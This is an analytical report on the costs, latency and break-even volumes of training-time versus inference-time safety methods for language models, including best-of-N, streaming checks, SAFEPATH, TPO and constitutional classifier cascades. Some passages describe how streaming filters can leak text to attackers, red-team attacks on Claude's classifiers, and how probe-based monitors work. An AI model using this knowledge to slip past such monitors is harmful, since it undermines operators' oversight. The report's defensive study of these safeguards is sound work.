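| 16 answers in sequence, then scoring | 52 seconds | 52 seconds | 29 |
| 16 answers in parallel, then scoring | 4.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 29 |
| One answer, check before display | 3.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 2 |
| One answer, check during streaming | 0.01 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 2 to 6 |

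Writing 16 answers one after another multiplies the delay by 16 and occupies the chip throughout. But the operator can score each answer as it arrives and stop at the first one that passes a threshold. If 90% of answers pass, the model writes about 1.1 answers per query on average. Prompts that mostly produce harmful answers would still take much longer.

Writing 16 answers in parallel takes only about 0.1 seconds longer than writing one, and scoring them adds another second. A verifier with 1 billion parameters would cut the scoring time to about 0.13 seconds. The system can't show any text until the verifier has scored all the answers, because the scores determine which one it shows.

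Parallel sampling makes very slow requests more common, since the longest answer determines the wait. If 1% of single answers take more than ten seconds and answer lengths are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 takes that long is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%. But answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so the real increase would probably be smaller, and a cap on length would limit it further.

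The additional answers add little delay or hardware use only while the chip has room for them. Suppose a chip can generate 64 answers at once and has a queue of users. It can give 64 users one answer each, or serve four users with best-of-16. Both batches take about the same time to generate, but best-of-16 needs 16 times as many chips to handle the same traffic, even before scoring. With too few chips, users wait longer in the queue.

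**A check before display.** Checking the answer before displaying it hardly changes the total time, but the user sees nothing for 3.3 seconds instead of seeing text almost immediately. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for its safety-check software, describes this approach as the default and recommends it where safety matters most. The relative delay is smaller for a reasoning model, which may spend 40 seconds writing 5,000 hidden tokens before it starts its answer. An operator can shorten the wait by releasing the answer in chunks. With chunks of 50 tokens, the first text would appear in under half a second, but a check that has read only the opening may approve an answer that later turns harmful.

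A check that runs while the answer streams adds no visible delay if it has its own computing capacity. It may need more computation than a single check at the end. If it rereads everything after each 50 tokens, it processes 2,600 tokens instead of 500, though it can avoid this by keeping its own key-value cache. In OpenAI's software, checks on the prompt still run first, so they can delay the first token.

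Showing text before a check finishes reduces safety somewhat. OpenAI warns that prohibited text may briefly appear before the check stops it. The AWS guide *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* gives the same warning about the asynchronous mode of a similar service, and adds that this mode can't mask sensitive information. An attacker's program can save the text as it arrives. A fair comparison should therefore count harmful text that reached the user as a failure, even if the check later blocked the rest of the answer.

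### Measured delays on reasoning tasks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that the method that used fewer tokens took longer to run. They gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model 500 competition mathematics problems. One method had the model write a single long chain of reasoning, and the other had it write many shorter solutions in parallel and take a majority vote. At similar accuracy, the long chain used about a ninth as many tokens, but parallel sampling was 1.6 times faster.

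Increasing the number of parallel solutions from 1 to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no added delay. Increasing it to 64 raised accuracy only slightly more, and the larger key-value cache began to slow the model down. The researchers state that the result applies to small batches, where memory traffic dominates. On a busy service, the ninefold difference in tokens would matter more.

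Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, likewise expect the delay of best-of-N to grow "only modestly with N". They contrast it with beam search, which has to stop for scores at every step. To choose a method for each question, they maximize

accuracy − λ_T · tokens − λ_L · seconds

where λ_T and λ_L are the amounts of accuracy a developer would give up to save one token or one second. This makes the choice between computation and delay explicit. Their timings come from one A100 that handled one question at a time, however, so they don't include the queues that additional samples could cause.

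### EcoAlign's comparison with best-of-5

For safety methods, the way an experiment arranges its samples can decide how slow best-of-N appears. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *EcoAlign*, present an inference-time method for models that read both images and text. The model builds a graph of possible reasoning steps, rates each one for safety, usefulness and cost, and discards unsafe steps. It then picks the path with the highest

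(safety × usefulness) / cost

where the path is only as safe as its least safe step. The results below are for GPT-4o, with scores averaged over three safety tests and three usefulness tests. Cost and delay are multiples of an ordinary answer.

| Method | Safety | Usefulness | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 55.2 | 70.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-5 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
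| Graph search without a budget | 73.4 | 77.2 | 36.7 | 20.9 |
| EcoAlign | 91.8 | 85.8 | 31.9 | 16.4 |

EcoAlign dominates the unlimited graph search, and it is far safer than best-of-5. But it costs almost six times as much as best-of-5 and takes about three times as long. If an ordinary answer takes 3 seconds, EcoAlign takes 49. (The paper's text gives the delay as "16.4s", but the table's caption says that the figures are multiples.)

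Cheng and colleagues don't say whether best-of-5 generated its answers in sequence or in parallel. Its delay of 5.2 suggests that it did so in sequence, with 0.2 for choosing the winner. If it had generated them in parallel, its delay might have been little more than 1.2, and EcoAlign's delay would then have been nearly 14 times as long instead of three times. The cost would have stayed at 5.6, because Cheng and colleagues calculated it from token prices.

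The experiment also didn't include best-of-N at EcoAlign's budget. If each sample uses 1.12 units, as in best-of-5, a budget of 31.9 units allows about 28 samples. Best-of-28 might still be much less safe than EcoAlign, since the first four additional samples added only 3.6 points. But the experiment doesn't show how much of EcoAlign's advantage comes from its search method and how much from its larger budget.

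VLM-Guard, which filters or rewrites harmful requests and answers, is a stronger competitor in the paper's main results. It averaged 79.4 on safety and 67.2 on usefulness at a cost of 3.1. EcoAlign's cost in those results is 21.2, and the higher figure of 31.9 includes building the entire search graph. Even at the lower figure, EcoAlign cost about seven times as much as VLM-Guard for 12 more points of safety and 19 more of usefulness. Those gains could justify the extra cost, but VLM-Guard achieved most of the safety improvement at a much lower cost.

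Cheng and colleagues describe training-time methods as "massive sunk costs", but they compared EcoAlign only with other inference-time methods. If the cost of training is sunk, it gives a developer no reason to avoid the trained model.

### How fine-tuning changes running time

Training-time methods can also change the delay at each use by making a model's answers longer or shorter. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on two reasoning models. Its method trains a model to start its reasoning about harmful prompts with the phrase "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. The paper also tested an inference-time version, which adds the phrase at each use without any training.

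The table shows how many seconds a model took to complete a test, averaged over two math tests and one science test. Task Arithmetic takes the weight changes that training on harmful answers would cause and subtracts them from the model's weights.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 1,529 | 3,087 |
| DirectRefusal | 342 | 2,345 |
| SafeChain | 1,841 | 3,377 |
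| SAFEPATH, with training | 1,343 | 3,284 |
| SAFEPATH, phrase added at each use | 1,414 | 2,619 |
| Task Arithmetic | Not tested | 14,241 |

DirectRefusal cut the smaller model's running time by 78%, partly because the model stopped reasoning properly. Its accuracy on the science test fell from 54.6% to 38.9%. SafeChain preserved more of the reasoning but made the same model 20% slower.

Task Arithmetic was the slowest method by far. The paper reports that it took nearly 10 times as long as the original model, but this is true of only one mathematics test (35,673 seconds against 3,694). On the other two tests the slowdown was less than 30%, so a developer who timed only those would have missed the large slowdown on the third. Over all three tests, Task Arithmetic's average running time was 4.6 times the original model's.

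SAFEPATH itself had a small effect on running time, slowing one model and speeding up the other. On the 8-billion-parameter model, training took 1.5 minutes, and the trained model took 590 seconds longer than the original to complete the three tests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, training took 4.1 minutes, and the tests ran 559 seconds faster. The paper gives only one timing per test, so these differences could be partly chance. Still, a change of a few percent in running time can almost immediately add or save more time than such a short training run took.

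The two versions of SAFEPATH also allow a direct comparison of training and inference. Adding the phrase at each use needed no training, and on the 8-billion-parameter model it took 20% less time than the trained version, with similar accuracy. But its average harmfulness score on two safety tests was 15.3, compared with 3.9 for the trained version and 36.8 for the original model. On the smaller model, the score was 18.5 without training and 11.6 with it, and the trained version was also slightly faster. Training takes less than five minutes, so for most developers the difference in safety would matter more than the time saved by skipping it.

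## Spreading a one-time training cost over many uses

A method that costs more at every use can still be cheaper overall if people seldom use the model. The argument from the expense of retraining depends on its fourth premise, that the model answers too few queries for the extra cost per use to add up to more than the cost of training.

### The break-even volume

Let F_T be the fixed cost of a training-time method and c_T its cost per use, and let F_I and c_I be the same costs for an inference-time method. Over Q queries, the totals are

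training-time: F_T + Q · c_T

inference-time: F_I + Q · c_I

The two totals are equal at the break-even volume,

Q* = (F_T − F_I) / (c_I − c_T)

The numerator is the additional fixed cost of training, and the denominator is what training saves at each use. Papers that mention a trade-off usually have the first row of this table in mind, but there are five others:

| Fixed costs | Per-use costs | Q* | Cheaper method |
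|---|---|---|---|
| F_T > F_I | c_I > c_T | Positive | Inference-time below Q*, training-time above |
| F_T < F_I | c_I < c_T | Positive | Training-time below Q*, inference-time above |
| F_T > F_I | c_I < c_T | Negative | Inference-time at every volume |
| F_T < F_I | c_I > c_T | Negative | Training-time at every volume |
| Equal | Different | Zero | The one with the lower per-use cost |
| Different | Equal | Undefined | The one with the lower fixed cost |

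A negative Q* means that one method is cheaper both to set up and to run. LARA's comparison with SafeDPO falls in the fourth row if the two scorers are as large as the main model. The formula also assumes that the methods are equally safe and useful. Zhao and Ren (2026) impose the same condition in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, where they measure a better model design's benefit as the total preprocessing, training and serving cost it saves "at matched task quality".

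*Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports how many tasks an AI agent must complete before the method recovers its fixed cost. The method changes no weights, but a strong model must first complete 500 tasks at $0.059 each, or $29.50 in total. A cheaper model then does the remaining tasks with the most relevant of those examples in its prompt, and the strong model takes over a step whenever three samples from the cheaper one disagree. This costs $0.024 per task and gives slightly better results than the strong model alone. The saving of $0.035 per task recovers the $29.50 after 843 tasks. The test had only 134 tasks, too few to reach that point, but anyone planning a larger job can use the published figure to judge whether the method would save money.

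### A worked example with best-of-20

The LARA study's comparison of best-of-20 with Safe-RLHF is a realistic example. Chittepu and colleagues trained Safe-RLHF on four A100 chips but give no running time, so suppose the reinforcement learning took 24 hours, or 96 A100-hours. Suppose also that the main model and the two scorers have 3 billion parameters each, that prompts have 100 tokens and that answers have 300. As before, the compute used to train the scorers cancels out.

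Best-of-20 adds 19 answers to each query and scores all 20:

writing: 19 × 300 × 2 × 3 billion = 3.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs

scoring: 20 × 400 × 2 × 6 billion = 9.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs

That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ additional FLOPs per query, about three-quarters of which come from scoring. At 40% of peak speed, 96 A100-hours provide 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Dividing this total by the additional FLOPs per query gives a break-even volume of about 330,000 queries. LARA's calibration on 40,000 answers takes as much computation as about 2,000 queries, so including it lowers the break-even volume by less than 1%.

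Calculating with chip time gives the same result. The additional work takes an A100 about 1.05 seconds per query, and 96 hours is 345,600 seconds. In this calculation, the figure of 40% of peak speed applies only to serving. The laboratory pays for 96 hours of training no matter how efficiently it uses the chips, but if serving reaches only 20% of peak speed, each query takes twice as long and the break-even volume halves.

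At $1.50 an hour, the training costs $144 and best-of-20 adds about 0.044 cents per query. Amortization spreads the $144 over the queries served, which comes to 1.4 cents per query for 10,000 queries and 0.0014 cents for 10 million. Training would break even with best-of-20 after 11 months for a prototype with 1,000 queries a day, or after eight hours for a service with a million a day.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The engineer's wage and the number of trial runs are invented.

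| Change | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| None | 330,000 |
| 5 samples instead of 20 | 1.4 million |
| 10 samples on average | 670,000 |
| One scorer instead of two | 520,000 |
| Scorers with 7 billion parameters each | 170,000 |
| Answers of 1,000 tokens | 110,000 |
| Writing at 10% of peak speed, scoring still at 40% | 180,000 |
| Nine trial runs before the final training run | 3.3 million |
| Two more weeks of an engineer's time for training, at $100 an hour | 19 million |

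Staff time has the largest effect, because wages come to $8,000 and chip rent to $144. For a small model, whether training pays off may depend mostly on how much work the setup takes. A laboratory that already has a working training program avoids most of that work.

The rows with fewer samples assume that safety stays the same, which may not be true. Ordinary best-of-N uses the same N for every prompt. *AdaBoN* (2025) proposes adapting N to each prompt, which is one way to reduce the average number of samples without reducing every prompt's samples equally.

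The table omits model size because it can cancel out. If the main model and both scorers were ten times as large, and training used the same number of tokens, the training run and each query would both take ten times the computation. Longer answers from the trained model also matter little in this comparison. If training made answers 20% longer, the extra 60 tokens would take 3.6 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, or 0.3% of the computation that best-of-20 adds.

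### Measured training costs from Ultra-DPO

Few papers report how long their training took. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports it for four methods, each used to train Qwen2.5-7B on four H100 chips. The training data was HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Two of the four methods, PPO and GRPO, are forms of reinforcement learning that need a reward model. PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards, while GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. Ultra-DPO, the paper's new method, adds a term to DPO in which the model writes its own answers and scores them by

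β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

This is the reward that DPO learns implicitly, so Ultra-DPO, like DPO, needs no separate reward model.

In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's answers to the answers the model gave before this stage. The last column is calculated for best-of-20 with one 7-billion-parameter reward model, prompts and answers of 256 tokens each (the study's limits), and chips running at 40% of peak speed. An H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, so best-of-20 adds about 0.53 seconds of chip time to each query.

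| Method | Reward model, GPU-hours | Main model, GPU-hours | Win rate | Break-even with best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 18.70 | 84.4% | 42,000 |
| Ultra-DPO | 0 | 27.88 | 87.8% | 100,000 |
| GRPO | 12.54 | 18.06 | 81.6% | 120,000 |
| PPO | 12.54 | 45.57 | 79.8% | 310,000 |

Best-of-20 also needs the reward model, so the reward model's 12.54 GPU-hours cancel in the comparisons with GRPO and PPO but count against best-of-20 in the other two. DPO takes only 6.16 GPU-hours more than the reward model, which is why it breaks even so early. A paper that compared best-of-20 only with PPO would report a break-even volume seven times as high as a paper that compared it only with DPO, although PPO had the lowest win rate of the four. The study didn't test best-of-20, so all four break-even volumes depend on the assumption of equal quality.

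The measurements also allow a rough check of the 96 A100-hours in the earlier example. PPO's 45.57 H100-hours on a 7-billion-parameter model correspond to about 62 A100-hours on a 3-billion-parameter model, if both chips run at the same share of their peak speeds. Safe-RLHF also runs a second scorer, so 96 hours is plausible.

The published hours cover one run per method. He et al. list the settings they searched, which allow 24 combinations for DPO, 15 each for GRPO and PPO, and 100 for Ultra-DPO, but they don't say how many they ran. Running every combination would take 449 GPU-hours for DPO, 334 for GRPO (including five trial runs of the reward model) and 2,788 for Ultra-DPO. Ultra-DPO would therefore need about eight times as many GPU-hours as GRPO, although a single run of it takes fewer. With a full search, the break-even volumes would be 2.6 million queries for DPO, 1.8 million for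 GRPO and 18 million for Ultra-DPO.

Developers need to do some searching to find a good weight for Ultra-DPO's additional term. A weight of 0.03 gave the 87.8% win rate, but the final win rate was 54.9% with 0.05 and 2.2% with 0.10. The researchers found that 0.03 worked on all their tasks, so a developer who copies it may need few trial runs.

Chip time also excludes the cost of collecting human comparisons. Ultra-DPO trained on half of the comparisons beat every other method trained on all of them. Using half saves 85,000 comparisons, worth $8,500 at a hypothetical price of ten cents each, while the training run costs $56 at $2 per GPU-hour. Best-of-20 would also need comparisons to train its reward model, so both methods have the same labeling cost unless one needs fewer comparisons.

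### One query against a whole training run

Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) is an inference-time method that has the model revise its own answers. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, describe the steps:

1. The model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model compares the best answer with the worst and writes a critique.
3. It turns the critique into suggestions for improvement.
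4. It writes five new answers that follow the suggestions, and the reward model scores those too.

The standard setting repeats steps 2 to 4 once more and returns the highest-scoring of all 15 answers.

The paper compares TPO with DPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It reports 72,840 PFLOPs for DPO training (one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOPs) and 9.3 PFLOPs per query for TPO, which it calls less than 0.01% of the training. It concludes that TPO works at "a negligible fraction of the computational cost". But this compares the compute for one query with the compute for a training run that serves every query. Dividing 72,840 by 9.3 shows that TPO uses as much compute as the DPO training after about 7,830 queries. Subtracting the compute for the trained model's own answer from the 9.3 raises this break-even point slightly, to 8,400 queries at most.

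The percentage is also slightly wrong. The ratio is 0.013%, as the slides that Li and colleagues prepared for the ICML conference correctly show.

Both underlying figures are plausible. The training set had 64,000 examples with a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, and DPO takes about 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, including the reference model. That gives 73,400 PFLOPs if each example counts as one sequence of maximum length. Each example actually contains two answers, which could double the total, but most answers are shorter than the maximum. For TPO, 9.3 PFLOPs equals about 16 passes through the model at the 4,096-token maximum, and the procedure makes 19 calls, most of them probably shorter than the maximum.

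The training figure excludes the compute used to prepare the data. For each prompt, Li and colleagues had the model write five answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst for DPO. Generating these 320,000 answers at 2,048 tokens each would take about 92,000 PFLOPs, more than the training itself. Including this compute raises the break-even volume to about 18,000. Both methods use the reward model, so its compute counts toward both.

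Even 18,000 queries is few for a working service. The paper's six test sets contain 3,455 prompts, and running TPO on all of them once takes about 32,000 PFLOPs, or 44% of the DPO training. The researchers also tested a larger setting with five rounds and 20 answers at a time, generating 120 answers per query instead of 15. If computation grew in proportion, one pass through the same prompts would take more than three times as much as the DPO training.

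The case for TPO is stronger on quality, where it beat DPO on every test with the same reward model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, TPO scored 69.7 to DPO's 50.4. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, it scored 90.4 to DPO's 89.8. The other safety test, BeaverTails, is weaker evidence because the reward model that TPO used to choose answers also scored them. At high volumes, then, a developer would be paying for better answers to general requests, with little independent evidence of greater safety.

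The two methods can also work together. When Li and colleagues applied TPO to a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained on human preferences, its scores rose on every test. But an 8-billion-parameter model got worse with each round. The researchers suggest that small models may need special fine-tuning to use TPO, which would add a training cost to the method.

### Uncertain demand and short lifetimes

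A developer rarely knows Q in advance. If it can choose only once and wants the lowest expected cost, it can compare the expected number of queries with Q*, because both total costs are linear in Q. Suppose the product in the worked example has a 90% chance of receiving 50,000 queries and a 10% chance of receiving 10 million. The expected number is about a million, so training beforehand has a lower expected cost than never training, even though the product has a 90% chance of staying far below the break-even volume.

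Waiting is better still. The developer can start with best-of-20 and train only if usage reaches 330,000 queries.

| Plan | Additional cost at 50,000 queries | Additional cost at 10 million queries | Expected additional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train first | $144 | $144 | $144 |
| Never train | $22 | $4,364 | $456 |
| Train after 330,000 queries | $22 | $288 | $48 |

Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. A skier who rents until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buys, never spends more than twice what the best choice in hindsight would have cost. By the same rule, a developer can start with an inference-time method even for a service that may become large, and switch to a training-time method once the amount spent on inference equals the cost of training,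 provided the inference-time method is safe enough to use until then.

A training-time method changes one model's weights, so the developer has to apply it again to each new model. The developer can therefore spread its cost only over the queries that one model answers before being replaced. At a break-even volume of 330,000 queries, a model in service for a year has to answer about 900 a day to reach that volume. A model in service for 90 days has to answer about 3,700 a day, and one in service for 30 days has to answer 11,000.

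If the scorers still rate a new model's answers well, the laboratory can reuse them for either method, and best-of-20 needs only a new calibration. For the first model, best-of-20 needs 12.54 GPU-hours for its reward model, and DPO needs only 6.16 more. For the second, the reward model already exists, so all 18.70 of DPO's GPU-hours are additional, and the break-even volume triples to about 126,000. Frequent model replacement therefore favors inference-time methods with reusable verifiers, though a busy service would still exceed that volume in a day.

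### Falling prices

A developer pays for training before release but pays for inference over the following months, when computation may be cheaper. Suppose that a service receives q queries a year, that the extra cost per query is e today, and that prices fall smoothly by a factor of d each year. The additional spending over t years is

q · e · (1 − d^(−t)) / ln d

However long the service runs, this can't exceed q · e / ln d. If training costs more than that, it never pays for itself.

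The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of price decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which gives d = 1.3 for a fixed model run on newer chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Much of that decline comes from switching to smaller or more efficient models, so it doesn't describe the price of a fixed model.

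Historical price lists can mislead in the same way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold drop, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about a fourfold drop per year, but the two prices are for different models.

In the worked example, training breaks even after 12 months for a service with 330,000 queries a year if prices stay constant. With d = 1.3, it breaks even after about 14 months. With d = 13, it never breaks even, because all future spending on best-of-20 would total less than five months' spending at today's prices. Someone who mistook the 13-fold figure for the price decline of a fixed model would wrongly conclude that training could never pay for itself.

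A developer could get more of the 13-fold decline by moving to a new model each year, but it would have to repeat the safety training each time. That training might also be cheaper on the new model, particularly if the model is smaller. The right calculation covers both methods across all planned replacements, using the training cost and the cost per query at each date.

### Turning sampling into training

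A developer can convert the cost of best-of-N from a per-use cost into a fixed one by training the model to imitate the procedure's output. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N returns answer y with probability

π_bon(y) ≈ N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y)

where F(y) is the share of the model's answers that score lower than y. (The approximation is good when no single answer is very likely.) *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) fine-tunes the model to minimize KL(π ‖ π_bon), the distance from its own distribution to this one. Substituting the formula shows that this is the same as maximizing

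(N − 1) · E[log F(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is the RLHF goal with log F as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). A larger N therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. To the extent that the training succeeds, the developer can generate one answer instead of N.

BoNBoN, another method of this kind, has the model write N answers to each training prompt. It then fine-tunes the model on the best answer and trains it to prefer the best to the worst. For the 3-billion-parameter model in the worked example, running best-of-20 on 20,000 training prompts takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and one pass of each kind of training adds about 0.5 × 10¹⁸. The total equals the extra computation needed to run best-of-20 on about 24,000 queries, so a service that expects more queries than that would save computation by training.

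The break-even volume is close to the number of training prompts because preparing the data is the same work as serving those prompts with best-of-20. A service that already runs best-of-20 could save the scored answers and use them for training, if its privacy rules allow it. The remaining cost would then equal the cost of only about 4,000 queries.

In the experiments in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, the model trained to imitate best-of-N came closer to it than the other training methods did, but best-of-N itself was the most effective. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) tested BoNBoN and DPO on five models, using programming tasks. On models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, the two methods improved results in only about half of the cases. BoNBoN worked better than DPO on the DeepSeek models and worse on Llama. These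 tests measured code quality, not safety, but they show that a developer can't assume the training will preserve the benefit of sampling.

Training also gives up the flexibility of LARA, because changing the weight on harm or replacing a faulty scorer then requires another run.

### Safety reasoning as a mixed case

A training-time method can also raise inference costs. Training a reasoning model to work through written safety rules before it answers has a fixed cost, but the model then writes extra tokens whenever it considers the rules. SafeChain, which trains on long safety reasoning, made a 7-billion-parameter model 20% slower.

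Suppose the 3-billion-parameter model writes 150 tokens of safety reasoning for each query. Generating them takes 9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, which is less than 1% of what best-of-20 adds. But a safety classifier with 1 billion parameters takes only 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to read the 400-token exchange. If the classifier also takes less compute to train, it uses less total compute at every query volume, as in the third row of the table of sign cases.

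With 50 tokens of reasoning, the training-time method would use 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per query, saving 5 × 10¹¹ compared with the classifier. If its training took 10 more A100-hours, it would break even after about 9 million queries. A difference of 100 tokens therefore determines whether the method ever breaks even. Counting FLOPs also somewhat favors safety reasoning, because writing a token takes longer than reading one.

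A comparison that listed safety reasoning under "training" and set c_T to zero would miss all of this. To find c_T, a researcher has to measure the trained model's answers, including the hidden reasoning, on ordinary traffic.

### Choosing training and sampling together

The break-even formula compares two finished methods, but a developer can also combine some training with some sampling. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, study such a joint choice for pretraining. They start from a standard formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D. They then add a term for the number of samples k:

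L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. The developer chooses N, D and k to minimize L within two limits,

6 · N · D ≤ training budget

2 · N · k ≤ inference budget per token

A smaller model is weaker on each attempt but can make more attempts with the same compute. With an inference budget of 140 billion FLOPs per token, a model with 70 billion parameters can make one attempt, one with 7 billion can make 10, and one with 1 billion can make 70.

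The researchers fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and tested the models on eight tasks. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. The researchers then trained such models from scratch and confirmed that these models did better at the same budgets. The advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning, although the heavily trained models were harder to fine-tune.

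Two features of the study limit what this implies for safety methods. First, it counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is right, which assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute. With real scorers, additional samples would take more compute and help less. Second, it keeps the two budgets separate, so the calculation doesn't include the number of queries.

A single budget brings it in. If answers have T tokens and the service handles Q queries, the developer has to keep

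6 · N · D + 2 · N · k · T · Q

within one total. For a given model size, the best allocation makes the last FLOP spent on training reduce the error by as much as the last FLOP spent on sampling. Setting these two gains equal gives

k^(γ+1) = (3 · γ · G · D^(β+1)) / (β · B · T · Q)

For a given amount of training, the best number of samples per query therefore falls as the number of queries rises. If γ were 0.5, a service with ten times as many queries should draw about a fifth as many samples for each. The same reasoning would apply to safety training if its benefits followed similar curves, but a laboratory would have to measure whether they do. Drawing many samples per query could then be right for a small research tool and wasteful for a popular assistant, even if both used the same model.

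## Checking only suspicious traffic

The worked examples so far applied the same safeguard to every query, although almost all queries to a public model are harmless. An operator can instead run a cheap check on all traffic and pass only suspicious cases to a costlier check, an arrangement called a classifier cascade. If the first check costs c₁ per query, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost per query is

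c₁ + f · c₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) to compare safeguards for Claude, Anthropic's language model. They calculated f from harmless queries alone, assuming that harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

A cascade costs less than running the second check on everything if f is below 1 − c₁/c₂. When the first check costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as it passes on less than two-thirds of the traffic. But at that ratio it can never cut the cost by more than a factor of three, because every query still goes through the first check.

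### The 23.7% overhead of the first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two safety classifiers for Claude. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. Another model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests, they cut the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000) and added 23.7% to the cost of inference.

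Sharma and colleagues estimated that overhead from token counts and list prices. In 1,000 real exchanges, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. Anthropic's prices at the time, per million tokens, were $3 for prompts and $15 for answers with Sonnet, and $0.80 for prompts with Haiku. A million exchanges therefore cost about

Sonnet: 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15 = $67,100

classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80 = $15,900

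The ratio is 23.8%, almost the same as the published figure. It mostly reflects the ratio of the two models' prices for prompt tokens, because prompts made up 97% of the tokens. The percentage depends on the traffic as well as the classifiers. With the 100-token prompts and 400-token answers of earlier examples, the same classifiers at the same prices would add only 6% to the cost.

The paper's best-known results also come from different systems. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype that used Sonnet-sized classifiers and refused about 44% of traffic. A later version with the same broad coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74%. The 23.7% and 0.38% figures come from the chemical-weapons version, which the researchers tested only with automated evaluations.

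### From two classifiers to a cascade

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced that design in three steps. They had people attack each system and counted the "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows costs as percentages of the previous-generation system's cost.

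| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first step replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. This halved the rate of vulnerabilities but raised the cost by 50%, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers instead of a smaller one. On the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled, where answers were 3% of the tokens, the change would have added very little to the cost. The 2026 costs were therefore probably measured on different traffic or counted differently.

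The second step was the cascade. Its first stage was a model about a third as costly as the second stage, and it passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per query, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The paper reports that the first stage accounts for 0.333 of that 0.433, or 77%. Passing twice as much traffic to the next stage would therefore raise the total by only 23%, while halving the first stage's cost would cut it by 38%.

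Running the second stage on everything would use 1 unit of compute, so the cascade saves a factor of 2.3. The paper reports a larger saving, 5.4-fold compared with the exchange classifier, because the researchers also switched to a newer model and a more efficient pipeline. They attribute a threefold saving to the updated classifier alone, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. By the formula, the cascade saves a factor of 2.3, which leaves 2.3 for the update. The two splits needn't agree because the inputs are approximate, but in both, the update saved at least as much as the cascade.

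### Why a probe is almost free

In the third step, an activation probe replaced the first-stage classifier. The guarded model has already computed the activations in order to write its answer, so the only additional work is a weighted sum,

z_t = W · a_t + b

where a_t is the list of activations at token t, and W and b are numbers learned in training. A high z_t means that the text so far looks harmful. The system keeps a running average of these scores, so that one odd token doesn't set off the check, and passes the exchange on when the score crosses a threshold.

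Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the compute required with a model that has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads all of them uses 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, FLOPs per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion FLOPs per token, 21,000 times as many.

With c₁ close to zero, the average cost is about f · c₂. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average cost fell from 0.433c₂ to 0.055c₂. This is a factor of 7.9, which the paper reports as "roughly an 8x reduction".

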